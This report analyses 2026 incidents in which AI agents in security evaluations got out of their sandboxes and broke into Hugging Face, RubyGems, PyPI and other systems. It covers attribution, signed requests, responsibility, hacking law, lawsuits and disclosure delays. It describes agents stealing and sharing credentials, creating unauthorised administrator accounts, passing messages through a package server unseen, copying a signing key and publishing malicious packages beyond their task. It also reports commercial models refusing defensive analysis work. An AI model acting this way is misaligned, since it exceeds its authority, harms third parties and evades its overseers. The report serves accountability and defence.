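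Inside OpenAI, the difficulty was telling one run from another. Many runs had shared one credential, which OpenAI removed from new workloads before the July intrusion. According to Willison, the agents then found a way to exchange messages through the package server without logging in, so the server still could not reliably identify each sender. Agents had also created administrator accounts, and entries under those names did not lead to any employee. Investigators had to compare times, messages and transcripts instead.

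Hugging Face also had trouble analysing the attack with commercial AI models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying attack commands from an attacker writing them. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days. The refusals therefore probably caused little of the week's delay, but a victim without the hardware or staff to run its own model could lose much more time.

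### Which model, which run and which person

Hugging Face could not have known from the attack alone that it involved two models. An agent running on OpenAI's research model found a way to run code on one Hugging Face server, and an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol then did the same on another. Agents copy successful methods from one another, so finding the same method in two places is poor evidence that the same model was used. The activity that set off OpenAI's investigation came from a third model.

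OpenAI's public account also changed. It first described a combination of models "including" GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Fortune that these two models were part of a combination, which left open whether there were more. The technical report in August attributed the Hugging Face intrusion to only two models. Outsiders have to take that number largely on trust, although METR's analysis of the message board found the same two.

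A single action could also originate in several runs. The 14 Hugging Face credentials that one agent posted on 10 July became available to agents in later runs. The next day, agents in separate evaluations repeated a technique for reading protected files and shared a credential they had obtained that way. An agent in another run then used that credential to obtain keys to cloud storage. Attributing the action only to the last run would omit the runs that made it possible, so the finding should list every run that supplied a credential or a method.

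OpenAI reports that only a small number of its staff used the research model. This narrows the search for the person behind an action, but permission to use a model is different from approval of a particular test. OpenAI's account refers to on-call staff and incident-response leaders by role. The public may not need their names, but the developer needs a record of who approved the evaluation and what that person knew. Without that record, investigators may be able to find only the person who started the run.

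### When the victim has noticed nothing

Anthropic's investigators worked in the opposite direction, starting from stored transcripts. They therefore knew the run and could look up the model, but had to find out whose systems the model had entered. Two of the three organisations in the first group of incidents had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them, so the search could not have started with the victims.

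Claude Opus 4.7's victim was easy to identify because the model had targeted a company by name. The victims of the malicious package published by Claude Mythos 5 were harder to identify because the model had not chosen the 15 systems that ran it. PyPI's automatic defences removed the package, according to Anthropic, but the account behind it used an address from a free email provider, which would not have identified Anthropic as the source.

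A developer that finds such a run should therefore collect every outside address, account and published file in the transcript and try to find out who owns each one, though it may fail for some of them. Three days after Anthropic first notified the victims, it was still trying to reach the third organisation.

### Four months without an attacker at RubyGems

Sometimes a developer does not recognise an attack as the work of its own agents, even when the victim has noticed it. On 11 May 2026, agents began flooding RubyGems, a public registry for software written in Ruby, with malicious packages. RubyGems suspended new sign-ups for several days. In September the Nightingale Collective, a non-profit AI safety group, traced the attack to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI confirmed it, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*.

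The researchers had several clues that the agents were OpenAI's. Hundreds of the packages contained "oai" in their name or author field, and the code looked as if an AI had written it. The agents had also retrieved files in much the same way as agents that had turned a little-known German wiki into a message board, and OpenAI had already confirmed that the wiki agents were its own. Most of the files the two groups retrieved were different, but 49 were the same.

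Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, finds the similar habits the most convincing clue, and that seems right. Anyone can type "oai" into a form, to mislead investigators or for no reason. The wiki incident became public only in September, so nobody could have read about it in May and copied the agents' methods. The evidence was circumstantial until OpenAI confirmed it.

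Willison also asks whether OpenAI failed to find the attack in its logs or found it and kept quiet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* says two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that staff learned of the attack only from the Nightingale Collective. If they are right, OpenAI missed it while reviewing the Hugging Face intrusion and other activity from May. OpenAI described the agents' tasks as benign and the information as public, but the agents also tried to steal users' API keys. It is unclear whether they succeeded.

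Another attribution is less settled. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found that agents had used two Hugging Face accounts from 13 May to send unusually formatted files to the company's servers. He and others who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were looking for a way in, though they found no sign of a breach. Tom Hegel of the security company SentinelOne said the behaviour matched OpenAI's agents "to a tee". OpenAI confirmed that one of its agents used an exposed Hugging Face token on 13 May to look for a file. It said it had already disclosed the event and had told Hugging Face about the researcher's findings, but it did not confirm that the agents were probing for weaknesses.

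### Identifiers and signed requests

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, so that an investigator can find out whom to contact. For a security test, it makes sense to give each run its own identifier. Tarn Labs could assign run 137 a random number that outsiders could not interpret but that Tarn's staff could use to look up the model version, the transcript and the form signed by Lind and Achterberg.

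A bare number is easy to copy or invent, so Tarn could also sign its web requests cryptographically. It would keep a secret *private key* at the gateway outside the sandbox and publish a matching *public key* on its website. For each request, the gateway would use the private key to sign the destination, the time and the run's number. The receiving website could use the public key to check the signature, but not to create signatures. If someone copied the signature into a request to another site, or used it again the next day, the check would fail. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, published a standard for signing web requests in 2024.

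A single signed request would let the website identify Tarn, and Tarn could then establish the other three links from its own records. But the method works only while the traffic goes through the gateway. An agent that gets out by another route sends unsigned requests, and an agent responsible for adding its own identifier can leave it off. A relay may send a new request without the original signature. An agent that steals the private key can sign any request, which is a realistic danger, since OpenAI's agents copied the signing key of its package server. A valid signature also proves only who signed the request, not that the website's owner had agreed to it.

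Signed requests would have helped little in most of the 2026 incidents. Anthropic thought its tests had no internet access, so it would have had no reason to sign their traffic. Signed requests suit a test such as AISI's, in which evaluators deliberately allow internet access and know which route the traffic should take.

Unique credentials for each run help trace an action even after the traffic has left the developer's control. They do not identify an agent that logs in elsewhere with a stranger's password, but they show which run used the developer's own services immediately beforehand. Tarn could also give every sandbox a different machine name. The name of OpenAI's package server accidentally helped to identify the company, and a name unique to run 137 could lead investigators directly to that run's transcript if it appeared in a victim's logs.

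Marking the traffic can also spoil a test. An agent that sees the marker may behave better than it would if its requests seemed untraceable, and the target's defenders may block marked requests or ignore them as harmless. The gateway can hide the marker from the agent by adding it outside the sandbox, but hiding it from the defenders is harder. In an authorised test of a live network, the developer could leave the requests unmarked and give the list of sending addresses to one person at the target, who would reveal it only if the defenders were about to treat the test as a real emergency.

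### A contact point for victims

Identifiers are of little use if nobody answers questions about them. A developer could staff a contact point day and night, where victims could ask whether a particular action came from the developer's agents. The victim would supply the times, addresses, account names and machine names from its logs, and the developer would search its own transcripts and network records for matches.

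The two sides can compare stolen credentials without sending them to each other. Hugging Face could have sent OpenAI only a fingerprint of each stolen credential, calculated with the same kind of hash function that protects a log. OpenAI would then have compared these with fingerprints of the credentials in its agents' files. This is safe for long random keys but not for ordinary passwords, which are easy to guess and check against a fingerprint.

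A victim may not know which developer to ask. Hugging Face would have had to contact every company that might have run such a test, so a shared contact point that forwards questions to all developers would be more useful than a separate one for each.

Developers can miss their own systems' actions when they search their records. Anthropic's first search missed the transcript of its January incident, and OpenAI apparently missed the RubyGems attack for four months. A developer that answers "not ours" should therefore say which records it searched and for what period, and repeat the search if it later finds more records. "No match in our evaluation runs from 1 to 15 July" shows the victim what was checked, while a flat denial could lead investigators to pursue somebody else.

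### Accusing the wrong party

Schneier thinks that if the agents in the Hugging Face attack had belonged to a Chinese company, the result would have been an international crisis. The opposite mistake is also easy to imagine, because a hostile state or a criminal group could have left the same evidence. Between 13 and 20 July, Hugging Face had evidence of a skilled and persistent attacker that used stolen credentials and hid behind other people's systems. GTG-1002, which Anthropic linked to the Chinese state, had also given most of the work to agents.

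The RubyGems packages collected data from British local government websites, which could have looked like espionage by a foreign state. The data was already public, which puzzled the researchers who first studied the attack, because a spy would have had little reason to collect it that way.

The Hugging Face agents also behaved oddly for saboteurs. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's reconstruction, told Fortune that the agents made every destructive call to the company's cloud services in a mode that only simulates the effect. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to be related to security benchmarks. The datasets are the better clue to the agents' origin. A cautious spy might also simulate a dangerous command, but few people outside AI testing would want the solutions to a benchmark.

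How far a clue should change an investigator's mind depends on how much more often it appears when one explanation is true than when the other is. In terms of odds,

odds after the clue = odds before × (chance of the clue if a developer's test did it ÷ chance of the clue if someone else did)

Suppose, for illustration, that one such attack in ten comes from a developer's test, so the odds are 1 to 9. Hugging Face noticed that the agents seemed to use software designed for security research. If that clue appears in 90% of stray tests and 30% of other attacks, it triples the odds to 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. If a developer's internal server name appears in 50% of stray tests and only 0.5% of other attacks, it multiplies the original odds by 100, which gives a probability of about 92%. The investigator can multiply the effects of several clues only if they are independent. Ten packages with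 "oai" in their names are not independent clues, because the same agent or impostor may have made them all.

An attacker could copy a developer's name into files or claim to be running an evaluation, so that the victim mistakes the intrusion for a test and relaxes. The victim should check any such claim with the developer, using contact details it already has, and keep treating the activity as hostile until the developer can match it to a run.

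Innocent parties in the middle of the chain can also attract blame. Hugging Face stated that ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in running OpenAI's test, and it later amended its report to make clear that nobody had broken into Modal's own platform. Investigators can reduce this risk by stating which links they have established. For example, they can report that the traffic was relayed through an application hosted on Modal and that this does not identify the attacker.

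A victim can respond to an attack before it knows who is responsible. Hugging Face removed the agents from its systems a week before it learned whose they were. Governments may need to identify the attacker sooner if they are considering sanctions or retaliation, but they should first ask the main developers to search their records. A mistaken accusation against another state could be much harder to take back than a mistaken question to a developer, which wastes some staff time.

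## Who answers for the harm

Knowing which developer and which run an intrusion came from does not settle who owes the victim anything. When Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company, the test machines had been given internet access by mistake, two firms had failed to notice this, and nobody at either firm had chosen the victim.

Three kinds of responsibility are easy to confuse. The *duty to prevent* harm applies before and during a run. For example, somebody should have checked that the test had no route to the internet. The *duty to repair* begins after the harm, and includes telling the victim, helping it replace stolen passwords and paying for the work. *Legal liability* is what a court or regulator can impose, such as damages, an order to change a practice or a criminal sentence.

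An engineer may have had the duty to check the network, while the employer has the duty to repair the damage. A court may still find neither liable because no law applies. A developer can help to repair harm without admitting liability. In July, Anthropic said it was working with the two victims it had reached to put things right. Its statement does not mention compensation.

### How a gap opens between the parties

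Up to five parties can have a part in one test, and each can plausibly assume that another has dealt with the danger.

| Party | What it controls | What it may assume |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, its safeguards and the decision to test | The partner built the network, so the partner has sealed it |
| Evaluation partner | The practice network and the task | The developer knows what the model can do and has asked for the right limits |
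| Infrastructure supplier | The servers or software beneath the test | The customer has chosen safe settings |
| Team that ordered the run | The goal, the deadline and the number of runs | Security staff have checked the environment |
| Person who signed | The approval | The description on the form is accurate |

If all five make these assumptions, nobody tests the connection. Something like this happened between Anthropic and Irregular, whose misunderstanding left the test machines connected to the internet. Anthropic lists checks that could have exposed the problem, including testing every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs live. It says both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

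Anthropic does not say what the two companies had told each other. Irregular might have documented the connection in a file that Anthropic overlooked, or Anthropic might have asked for a sealed network and not received one. Those are different failures, and the published description is Anthropic's. Irregular was running its own investigation, which may divide the fault differently.

Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is the right approach to prevention, because the developer decides whether the model runs and can withhold it until somebody has checked the partner's work. But the statement covers only the fixes, and does not concede that Anthropic alone caused the harm or would pay for all of it. The approach could also obscure which of Irregular's procedures failed, which other developers need to know because Irregular tests their models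 too.

Infrastructure suppliers usually have a narrower duty. A customer left an application on Modal's platform open to anyone, and the customer was better placed than Modal to close it. The maker of a package server can't warn its users about a flaw it hasn't discovered, but it should fix the flaw promptly once somebody reports it.

### One accountable person for each duty

A developer can close these gaps by naming one person for each duty before the test begins. The list for Tarn Labs' sealed test of T-7, in the network Quillgate built, could look like this.

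| Duty | Accountable person | What others do | What the person should be able to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Petra Lind, head of cyber evaluations | Quillgate gives the owner's consent; Samuel Achterberg can refuse to countersign | The signed form with the consent attached |
| Scope | Samuel Achterberg, infrastructure security | Quillgate sets the network rules; Lind's team writes the agent's instructions | His own failed attempts to reach outside addresses |
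| Monitoring | Maud Ferrier, head of security monitoring | Quillgate sends its network logs to Tarn as the test runs | A practice alert that reached a person, and a complete list of runs |
| Stopping | The duty security engineer, who on 11 November is Joost Reinders | Quillgate shuts down the sandbox when he asks | How long the last practice stop took |
| Notification | Dilip Rao, head of incident response | Quillgate helps to identify affected systems; lawyers check the deadlines | A contact list, and a draft message that is ready to send |

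All five work for Tarn because Tarn hosts the model and can withdraw it without Quillgate's help. Quillgate still does much of the work and should name its own counterparts. Achterberg may let Quillgate configure the network, but if it is left open, he can't use the excuse that he thought Quillgate had closed it. He also needs the power to delay the test, because otherwise he would be responsible for a decision that Lind could make without him.

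Every duty should have an owner at all times. If Rao goes on holiday, a named deputy accepts his duty in writing, and Reinders hands his over to the next engineer at the end of his shift. The table leaves out the duty to repair because Tarn as a company should pay for it, not an employee who signed a form as part of the job.

### The risk of a scapegoat

Naming someone on a form makes them easy to blame. A company could dismiss the engineer who signed and take no action against the executive who set the deadline or refused to pay for a second check. Staff who expect this treatment will avoid signing, or write entries too vague for anyone to hold them responsible. They may also stop reporting near misses, which would do more damage than having no signature.

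OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue on 27 June without knowing that agents already controlled the package server. They had not created the shared credential that made this possible. They would have been obvious scapegoats, but dismissing them would have left the shared credential in place and their replacements just as uninformed.

The usual reply comes from *blameless review*, a practice common among teams that run large online services, which Anthropic cites for its own approach. Reviewers assume that people acted sensibly on what they knew, and ask what made the mistake possible. They still need to know who made each decision, because only that person can explain what was on the screen at the time. Accountability here means an obligation to check and explain. If Achterberg tested the network properly and Quillgate changed a setting an hour later, the review should produce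 a better rule about changes, with no penalty for Achterberg.

This answers most of the objection, but a company can promise only how it will treat its own staff. It can't bind a prosecutor, and a victim's lawyers may be able to obtain the review and quote it in court. The promise also shouldn't protect someone who invents the result of a network check. A developer can make the arrangement fairer by paying for its signatories' legal defence and requiring every review to examine decisions made by the people above them, including those about budgets and deadlines.

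### What the computer-misuse statutes require

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Its broadest offence applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds authorised access, and thereby obtains information. Another covers anyone who knowingly sends a program or command and intentionally causes damage without authorisation. Two more cover reckless or unintended damage, but only if the person intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation; carelessness about the access is not enough.

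A person commits an offence under section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 if they cause a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to a program or data, the access they intend is unauthorised, and they know this at the time. Under section 17, access is unauthorised if the person has neither the right to control it nor the consent of somebody who has that right.

A person can be guilty under section 1 of the Act even if nobody chose the target, because the intent need not be directed at any particular computer. Someone who told an agent to break into any hospital it could find might commit the offence without knowing which hospital it had entered. An evaluator running a sealed test differs because they intend access only to practice machines whose owner has agreed. Section 3, on impairing computers, extends to reckless damage, but it also requires the person to know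 that the act is unauthorised.

| Situation | What the person intends or knows | How well the statutes fit |
|---|---|---|
| A customer sends an agent to steal a competitor's files | Intends access without permission | Well |
| An agent leaves a sealed test and enters a stranger's server | Intends access to practice machines only | Poorly |
| An evaluator opens the internet, knowing that agents sometimes stray | Knows of a risk but not of any actual intrusion | Poorly |
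| A responder learns that an agent is inside a stranger's server and lets it continue | Knows that the access is unauthorised | Unclear, but much better than for the sealed test |

In the last situation, a developer that had no guilty knowledge when the run began may acquire it halfway through, so the log should record the time of an alert and the reason for each decision.

Both statutes apply to people and companies, not to models. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be an attack, but a prosecutor would normally have to prove what a person knew. It is unclear whether a court would ever treat a model's written reasoning as its developer's knowledge.

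### Decided cases and legal opinion

In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court ruled that people can't escape a knowledge requirement through *wilful blindness*. A defendant is wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Recklessness and negligence do not qualify. If a court applied the same test to hacking, it might cover a developer that switched off an alarm because it suspected an intrusion, but probably not one that merely neglected its logs.

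A law firm writing on Mondaq applies the doctrine to the CFAA and reports that no court has yet addressed criminal liability under the Act for autonomous hacking by an agent. Courts have begun to consider civil claims. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon objected to an AI browser that logged in to its customers' accounts with passwords the customers had supplied. The trial court granted a preliminary injunction. It found that the access could be unauthorised despite the customers' consent, because Amazon had expressly revoked permission. The injunction is on hold during an appeal.

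The firm predicts that courts could look at the state of mind of the companies that develop and supervise an agent, even if no person directed each step, but the court did not hold this. The facts also differ, since Perplexity built its browser to do things such as shopping on Amazon, whereas OpenAI did not send its agents to Hugging Face. The case would be more useful against a developer that kept an agent running after an owner had told it to stop.

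A California case may test the harder question. On 29 September 2026, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint relies on a state law against knowingly accessing a computer without permission or causing such access. It also relies on section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, which stops a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

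Section 1714.46 removes one defence, but defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability. LASST would also have to show that OpenAI acted knowingly. It claims that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. LASST may also have to establish that it can bring the claim, because the hacking statute gives its civil remedy to the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data.

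### Negligence, contract and earlier warnings

The CFAA also lets victims sue, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. They must prove a violation of the Act, including the intent it requires. The Act expressly excludes claims for the negligent design of software, so a victim probably could not use it to sue a developer for training a model carelessly.

Ordinary negligence suits a stray test better because it does not require intent. The victim has to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused a loss of a foreseeable kind. An American judge, Learned Hand, expressed the idea of reasonable care as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A person who omits a precaution is careless if

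B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Courts use the formula as a guide and seldom have real numbers to put into it, but it explains why earlier warnings matter.

Suppose that pausing an evaluation would cost $200,000 and an escape would cost outsiders $10 million. A developer with no sign of trouble might put the chance of an escape at 0.5%. The expected loss is then $50,000, less than the cost of pausing, so the developer can reasonably continue. After learning that agents have been moving between machines through a package server, it might raise its estimate to 10%. The expected loss is then $1 million, and continuing becomes hard to defend.

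Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone could have predicted the exact route. OpenAI can fairly reply that nobody knew about the flaw through which its agents reached the internet, but that argument addresses only the route. The evidence against OpenAI is strongest for the restart on 7 July, when responders already knew that agents had taken control of the server. Anthropic had received no comparable warning, but a quick test of the connection, which it did not run, would have taken so little effort that even a small probability of harm would have justified it.

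OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July also made it harder for other developers to claim that they did not foresee such harm. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler argues that the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures show the risk is "no longer hypothetical", though they do not establish an industry pattern.

Even a careless developer may not have to pay, because courts in England and many American states restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss. A company that spent weeks replacing passwords but suffered no property damage could lose its case for that reason.

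Contracts avoid some of these difficulties, since a company can usually enforce a promise without proving intent or carelessness. The agreement between Tarn and Quillgate should state who tests the network, who pays if it leaks, how quickly each must warn the other and what logs each can see. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check whether their agreements with model providers and evaluation vendors require notice of an incident that starts in a vendor's environment and reaches their own. But a stranger whose server an agent enters usually has no contract with either firm. Hugging Face is an exception because OpenAI was already its customer, so the terms of service between them might matter.

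These claims all depend heavily on evidence that the victim does not have. Lowenstein Sandler points out that in both the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the party responsible for the incident held the main record and reviewed it only after an unrelated event. A court can order a defendant to hand over such records, which gives developers a reason to keep fewer of them. The incentive is stronger because even a transcript that nobody read can help prove negligence, which depends partly on what the developer should have known. An unread transcript is much weaker proof of the actual knowledge that the hacking statutes require.

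Records can also help the developer. If OpenAI's staff had written down on 27 June why they thought the run was safe, a court could judge that reasoning by what they knew at the time. A company that deletes relevant records once it expects a lawsuit may be penalised for the deletion itself.

### The state lawsuits and investigations

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July intrusion and other incidents. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the intrusion "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

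California's complaint against OpenAI rests on two claims, neither of which is hacking. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that one claim concerns unfair competition, including allegedly misleading statements about safe testing. The other treats the testing as a *public nuisance*, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The nuisance claim lets the state challenge OpenAI's practices as a whole without having to prove that an employee meant to enter Hugging Face's systems.

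California wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to pay $2,500 for each violation by each of the two named defendants. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the penalties for both defendants would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be far higher if the court counted misled customers instead. The state's request for a court order changing how OpenAI tests its models is probably more important. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, sees another possible benefit in the evidence OpenAI would have to disclose. A settlement before trial could keep much of that evidence from becoming public.

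IBTimes UK reported that no court had ruled on these allegations. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It denies obstructing the state's investigation and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's technical report instead describes its staff tracing the activity from an internal alert and then contacting Hugging Face.

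Other states are pursuing OpenAI separately. Fifteen have demanded that it preserve its records of the intrusion, Myrow reports. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on its most advanced models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. On 18 November, Arizona's attorney general announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over what she called the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". She did not name the banks or the other companies, and NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents* notes that such investigations do not always lead to charges. At least eight states have also sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged harm to its users, but Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered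 Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes those as separate cases.

### The federal inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating the whole AI industry, including Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each, covering safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. By 4 November it had not announced any formal action against Anthropic or OpenAI, or a date for the testimony.

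The request for marketing material suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies promised about safety with what they did. Andrew Ferguson, its chairman, has said that reviews of the logs showed AI systems following their instructions and not acting on their own. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that OpenAI's agents recognised the attack as outside their task. A company can be responsible either way, but whether its agents follow instructions affects whether it should have written clearer ones or contained the agents more strongly.

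Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened his own inquiry in September. He asked OpenAI for internal communications and the reasons for its leaders' decisions by 1 October, and also asked, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). His subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, which ended without agreement on what to do next (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

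At the hearing, Hawley argued that AI companies should face the same product-liability rules as other manufacturers, which can make a manufacturer pay for a defective product even if it was careful. The bill he outlined that week is narrower. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that it would make companies liable for designing agents recklessly and users liable for deploying them recklessly. It would also let prosecutors charge a company that knew its agents could commit crimes and failed to create reasonable safeguards.

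The criminal provision would address the main difficulty with the existing hacking laws, because a prosecutor would have to show that the company knew what its agents could do, not that it knew about a particular intrusion. Developers run capability evaluations to learn this, so nearly all of them would meet the knowledge condition, and the main question at trial would be whether their safeguards were reasonable. The bill could also discourage developers from testing their models' abilities, unless failing to test counted against them.

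Hawley's inquiry may not continue in its present form. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress on 3 January 2027 and will then hold the power to issue subpoenas, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). Two Democrats at his hearing, Andy Kim and Richard Blumenthal, also criticised voluntary safety commitments, so their party may take up the subject even if it drops his bill.

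## Secrecy, notification and outside inspection

A court or a Senate committee can demand a developer's records only once somebody outside the company knows about an incident. Until then, the developer decides who hears about it. The developer often has good reasons to withhold some details, but hardly any of those reasons justify telling nobody about the incident.

### Reasons for secrecy

| What secrecy protects | The danger in publishing | Who can know at once | When the public can know |
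|---|---|---|---|
| An unpatched flaw | Attackers copy it | The software's maker | When a repair is ready, or after a fixed limit |
| A victim's identity | Embarrassment and further attacks | The victim and its regulator | When the victim agrees, or its customers need to act |
| Test contents | Later models learn the answers | The test's maintainers and an inspector | When the developer retires the test |
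| Trade secrets | Competitors copy the methods | An inspector bound to confidentiality | Conclusions at once, details as they lose value |
| A legal position | Opponents use admissions in court | The victim and regulators, who need the facts | Facts at once; legal advice can stay private |
| A state operation | The target learns of it | Judges, legislators or inspectors with security clearance | When the government declassifies it |

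Responders found signs of a takeover on 5 July, and the next day OpenAI reported the first flaw in its package server to JFrog, which makes the software. JFrog was the right company to tell early because it needed the details to repair the flaw, whereas publishing them would have helped attackers. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days before they publish a flaw, because a maker without a deadline may leave its customers exposed indefinitely.

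OpenAI's report doesn't name Organization 1, so outsiders can't ask that company to confirm that the agents did no more than use one account. An inspector could ask the company and publish its answer without naming it.

Secrecy about a test can hide the developer's own mistakes. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI left out the exact prompt it gave its agents, so readers can't judge for themselves how clearly the prompt set the limits. METR described the instructions in its own report, which is a reasonable compromise if the inspector is free to say that the instructions were unclear.

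Trade secrets are harder to handle because the information a company wants to withhold may be the evidence an inspector needs. METR notes that OpenAI removed some context about how it trained and used the research model behind most of the July attack. That context could help explain why the agents cooperated so readily. Anthropic cut much more from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says the redactions covered most of the evidence it had found most informative.

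Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended those redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, but accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. The second reason is about safety, so it can't be dismissed as just self-interest. But it also favours the company, so someone outside the company should review such decisions.

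Involving lawyers can add to the secrecy. CrowdStrike, a security company, was among the experts who assisted OpenAI's outside lawyers after the July intrusion. In the United States, such an arrangement can sometimes keep an expert's report from an opponent in court. But in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on its data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit. A developer can keep its lawyers' advice private and still tell a victim which passwords an agent took.

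### How long victims waited

| Incident | Action | Developer's discovery | Notice to the victim | Publication | Delay from action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July, link found on 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 9 days to notice |
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 10 September | 10 September, to the Australian government | By October | 84 days to notice |
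| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | By 24 July | From about 27 July | 30 July | About three to four months to first notice, for the earliest |
| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | At least six months to notice |
| Google, test in May | May | By September | – | Confirmed in September | Three to five months to publication |

These delays include the time the developer takes to discover the action and the time it then takes to tell the victim. In Anthropic's first three incidents, notification followed soon after discovery. The earliest incident dated from April and had gone unnoticed for at least 85 days by 24 July, but Anthropic began notifying victims about three days later. A law requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have changed little, but better monitoring could have shortened the delay by months.

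In the Hugging Face incident, too, most of the delay came before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The timing of the fourth Anthropic incident is less clear. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates the incident's discovery only to August and says that the company has notified everyone affected.

The delay in the Medicare case was 84 days, the longest of any case with exact dates for both access and notice. Medicare is the Australian government's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI testified about the delay at an Australian hearing in October. The most important date for such a hearing is the day an employee first saw evidence of the access, because the remedy depends on it. If that was in early September, OpenAI's monitoring had failed for most of the summer. If it was in July, when the company was already examining its logs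 because of Hugging Face, OpenAI waited weeks to tell the government.

Sometimes staff see part of an incident without recognising its importance. Around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI first described the message board publicly at a security conference on 5 August, ten weeks later. Other developers could have used an earlier warning, even one without a victim's name or technical details, to check their own package servers.

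A developer can notify a victim before it understands the incident. The first message can give the times, the addresses the agent used, the accounts it entered, the credentials it took, and a contact who will answer at any hour. At Tarn Labs, Dilip Rao could send this within hours and correct it later.

Whoever notifies the victim should leave out any explanation of what the agent believed. Anthropic says its wish to disclose quickly limited the analysis behind its first account, which it later withdrew. A hurried list of stolen credentials may also contain mistakes, but the victim can check the list against its own systems.

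### What inspectors saw at OpenAI and Anthropic

A developer can show an outside inspector records that it won't publish. METR has examined such records under several different sets of terms, two of which concerned the incidents of 2026.

| Term | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The Hugging Face intrusion | All four Anthropic incidents |
| Time allowed | Six days on site, after an initial plan for two | Eight weeks at first, extendable by agreement |
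| Dates examined | 26 June to 13 July, mainly 7–13 July | The incidents, and transcripts from outside those dates |
| Access to staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |
| Result | Report published on 26 August | No findings apparently published by 4 December |

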